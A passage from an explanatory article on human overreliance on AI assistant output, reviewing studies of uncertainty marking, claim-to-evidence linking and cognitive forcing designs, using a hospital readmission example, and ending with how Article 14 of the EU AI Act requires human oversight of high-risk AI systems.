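A developer then needs to know whether the finished paragraphs contain these warnings. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues propose a rating scheme, Project Comprehension, in which people score answers on six qualities, and apply it to 240 answers about decisions such as whether to withdraw from an approaching ship. About 15% of the answers seemed plausible, clear and useful but gave little indication of their sources or assumptions. However, the raters barely agreed on how well answers indicated their sources or assumptions. Their agreement was 0.13, where 0 is chance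 and 1 is perfect. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer gives a range, would probably produce more agreement than a five-point scale.

### The hospital's paragraph, rewritten

The assistant's original paragraph told the manager to expect fewer readmissions from more calls. Here is one alternative. It is an untested illustration that uses the invented records from earlier and adds an invented list of wards:

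> These records do not show that follow-up calls reduce readmissions. Of the patients who took a call, 14% returned within 30 days, compared with 26% of the others, a gap of 12 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 17). But the patients who took a call were healthier to begin with. Staff had rated 80% of them low-risk at discharge, compared with 20% of the others. Among patients with the same rating, there was no difference in readmissions, though the data are compatible with anything from six fewer to six more per 100 patients. That range could be wrong if the groups also differed in ways nobody recorded, such as how many patients lived alone. The figures cover 1,000 adults from the medical and surgical wards and may not apply to psychiatric patients.

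The conclusion comes first in case the manager reads no further. If the hospital had never recorded patients' risk, the assistant could still name risk as the most likely confounder, but it could not give the adjusted range.

The rewrite might also backfire because it is longer than the original, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone can raise trust. Researchers could test the rewrite by giving managers a paragraph in the old or the new style, based on either these records or a randomised trial in which the calls worked. The new style succeeds if it makes managers less willing to hire nurses based on the records but leaves them just as willing based on the trial. If it makes them less willing in both cases, it has only made them more cautious overall.

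### Marking the doubtful parts

The remaining remedies apply while someone is reading. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and showed them answers by GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and others saw shading on each word generated with high uncertainty.

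| Uncertainty marked for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the markings improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people accept about six percentage points more answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. This conflicts with *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, which found that highlighting words made people follow advice less. Readers may sometimes assume the unshaded words have been verified, but neither study tested that.

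Among people who saw a score for each step, the rate of clicking on links fell from 56% to 32%, and the rate of searching the web fell from 34% to 25%. Villavicencio and colleagues see a risk that such scores discourage independent checking. However, these people searched more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right, and their accuracy hardly changed, so they may simply have saved effort.

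*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) describes an interface that does more than mark the doubtful passages in a long answer. It also ranks them, explains what may be wrong with each, and suggests how to check it. In a test, 18 people aged 18 to 26 checked texts written by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Each person used both U-Lens and an interface that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support, and could make five checks per text.

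With U-Lens, the task took 22 minutes instead of 29, and people found it less mentally demanding. They wasted an average of 0.1 of their five checks on passages without an error, compared with 1.8 with the labels. They judged 72.5% of the checked passages correctly, compared with 62.5% with the labels, but with so few people that difference could be chance. Some participants worried about what U-Lens had not marked. One said there was no way they would check an error in an unmarked sentence.

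A further problem for a manager is that both designs mark doubt about the language model's own text. The assistant calculated the figure of 12 percentage points correctly, so it deserves no such doubt. Neither design can mark a range or a confounder that the text never mentions.

### Linking claims to evidence

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits an answer into separate claims, links each one to evidence in the source papers, and lists claims from those papers that the answer left out. A hospital version might link the 12-point gap to a row of output and list the interval as missing. It would need to extract claims reliably. PaperTrail's software recovered 62% of the known claims in one set of test papers and 88% in another.

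Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two short texts by Google's Gemini about missions to Mars, one with PaperTrail and the other with ordinary links to source passages. With PaperTrail, their trust in the language model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they kept about as much of its text (75%, compared with 73%). They also rated PaperTrail harder to use.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest several reasons. People had about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and learning a new interface took effort away from editing. Some may also have trusted the text more because the system showed its sources so openly, which would have offset the caution of others. The measure may also be a reason, because it counts how many words people changed, and correcting one wrong number changes very few.

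### Deciding before seeing the advice

An older approach makes people think before advice can influence them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs in which people had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or request it. The 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace in pictured meals, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

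When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 48% of people using these designs followed its advice, compared with 64% of people who saw the advice and its explanation straight away. People without AI did best on those questions, choosing the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people using these designs and 8% for people who saw the advice and explanation straight away.

Over all the questions, though, people chose the right ingredient about equally often with the forcing designs (57%) and without them (56%). Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, these figures imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%:

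- advice shown at once: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 ≈ 0.72
- forcing designs: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 ≈ 0.67

The forcing designs raised accuracy by 19 points on the questions with wrong advice and lowered it by about five on the rest. These changes improve overall accuracy when the advice is wrong a quarter of the time, but would lower it by about four points if the advice were wrong one time in 20.

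*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the most effective cognitive forcing designs as often frustrating or cumbersome. In Buçinca and colleagues' data, people found the forcing designs more complex, but their average ratings of trust, preference and mental demand did not differ significantly from those for immediate advice.

Deciding first is clearly not enough to prevent overreliance, which was still common in the loan experiment even though everyone decided first. Time may matter too. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) cites a study in which starting a task alone led to stronger critical thinking when people had enough time, which a manager between two meetings doesn't have.

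People also need a reason to check. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that overreliance falls when checking becomes more worthwhile. A hospital could do this by asking managers to record their own estimate before reading the assistant's, then comparing both with the true effect when a trial reveals it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these aims a legal duty. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially if the system makes recommendations for human decisions.

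PaperTrail's users became warier but kept just as much of the text, which suggests that awareness is a weak requirement. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It also does not mention ranges, extrapolation or confounding, though the duty to enable correct interpretation could cover all three. For example, a clinician cannot correctly interpret a 6% risk of death for a patient with asthma without knowing that earlier patients with asthma received intensive care.

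Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed it. It will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices.

The listed uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding who receives public benefits and triaging emergency patients. An assistant that helps a loan officer judge applicants would therefore probably have to comply. The hospital manager's assistant probably would not, because the decision to extend the phone calls concerns a programme rather than individual patients.
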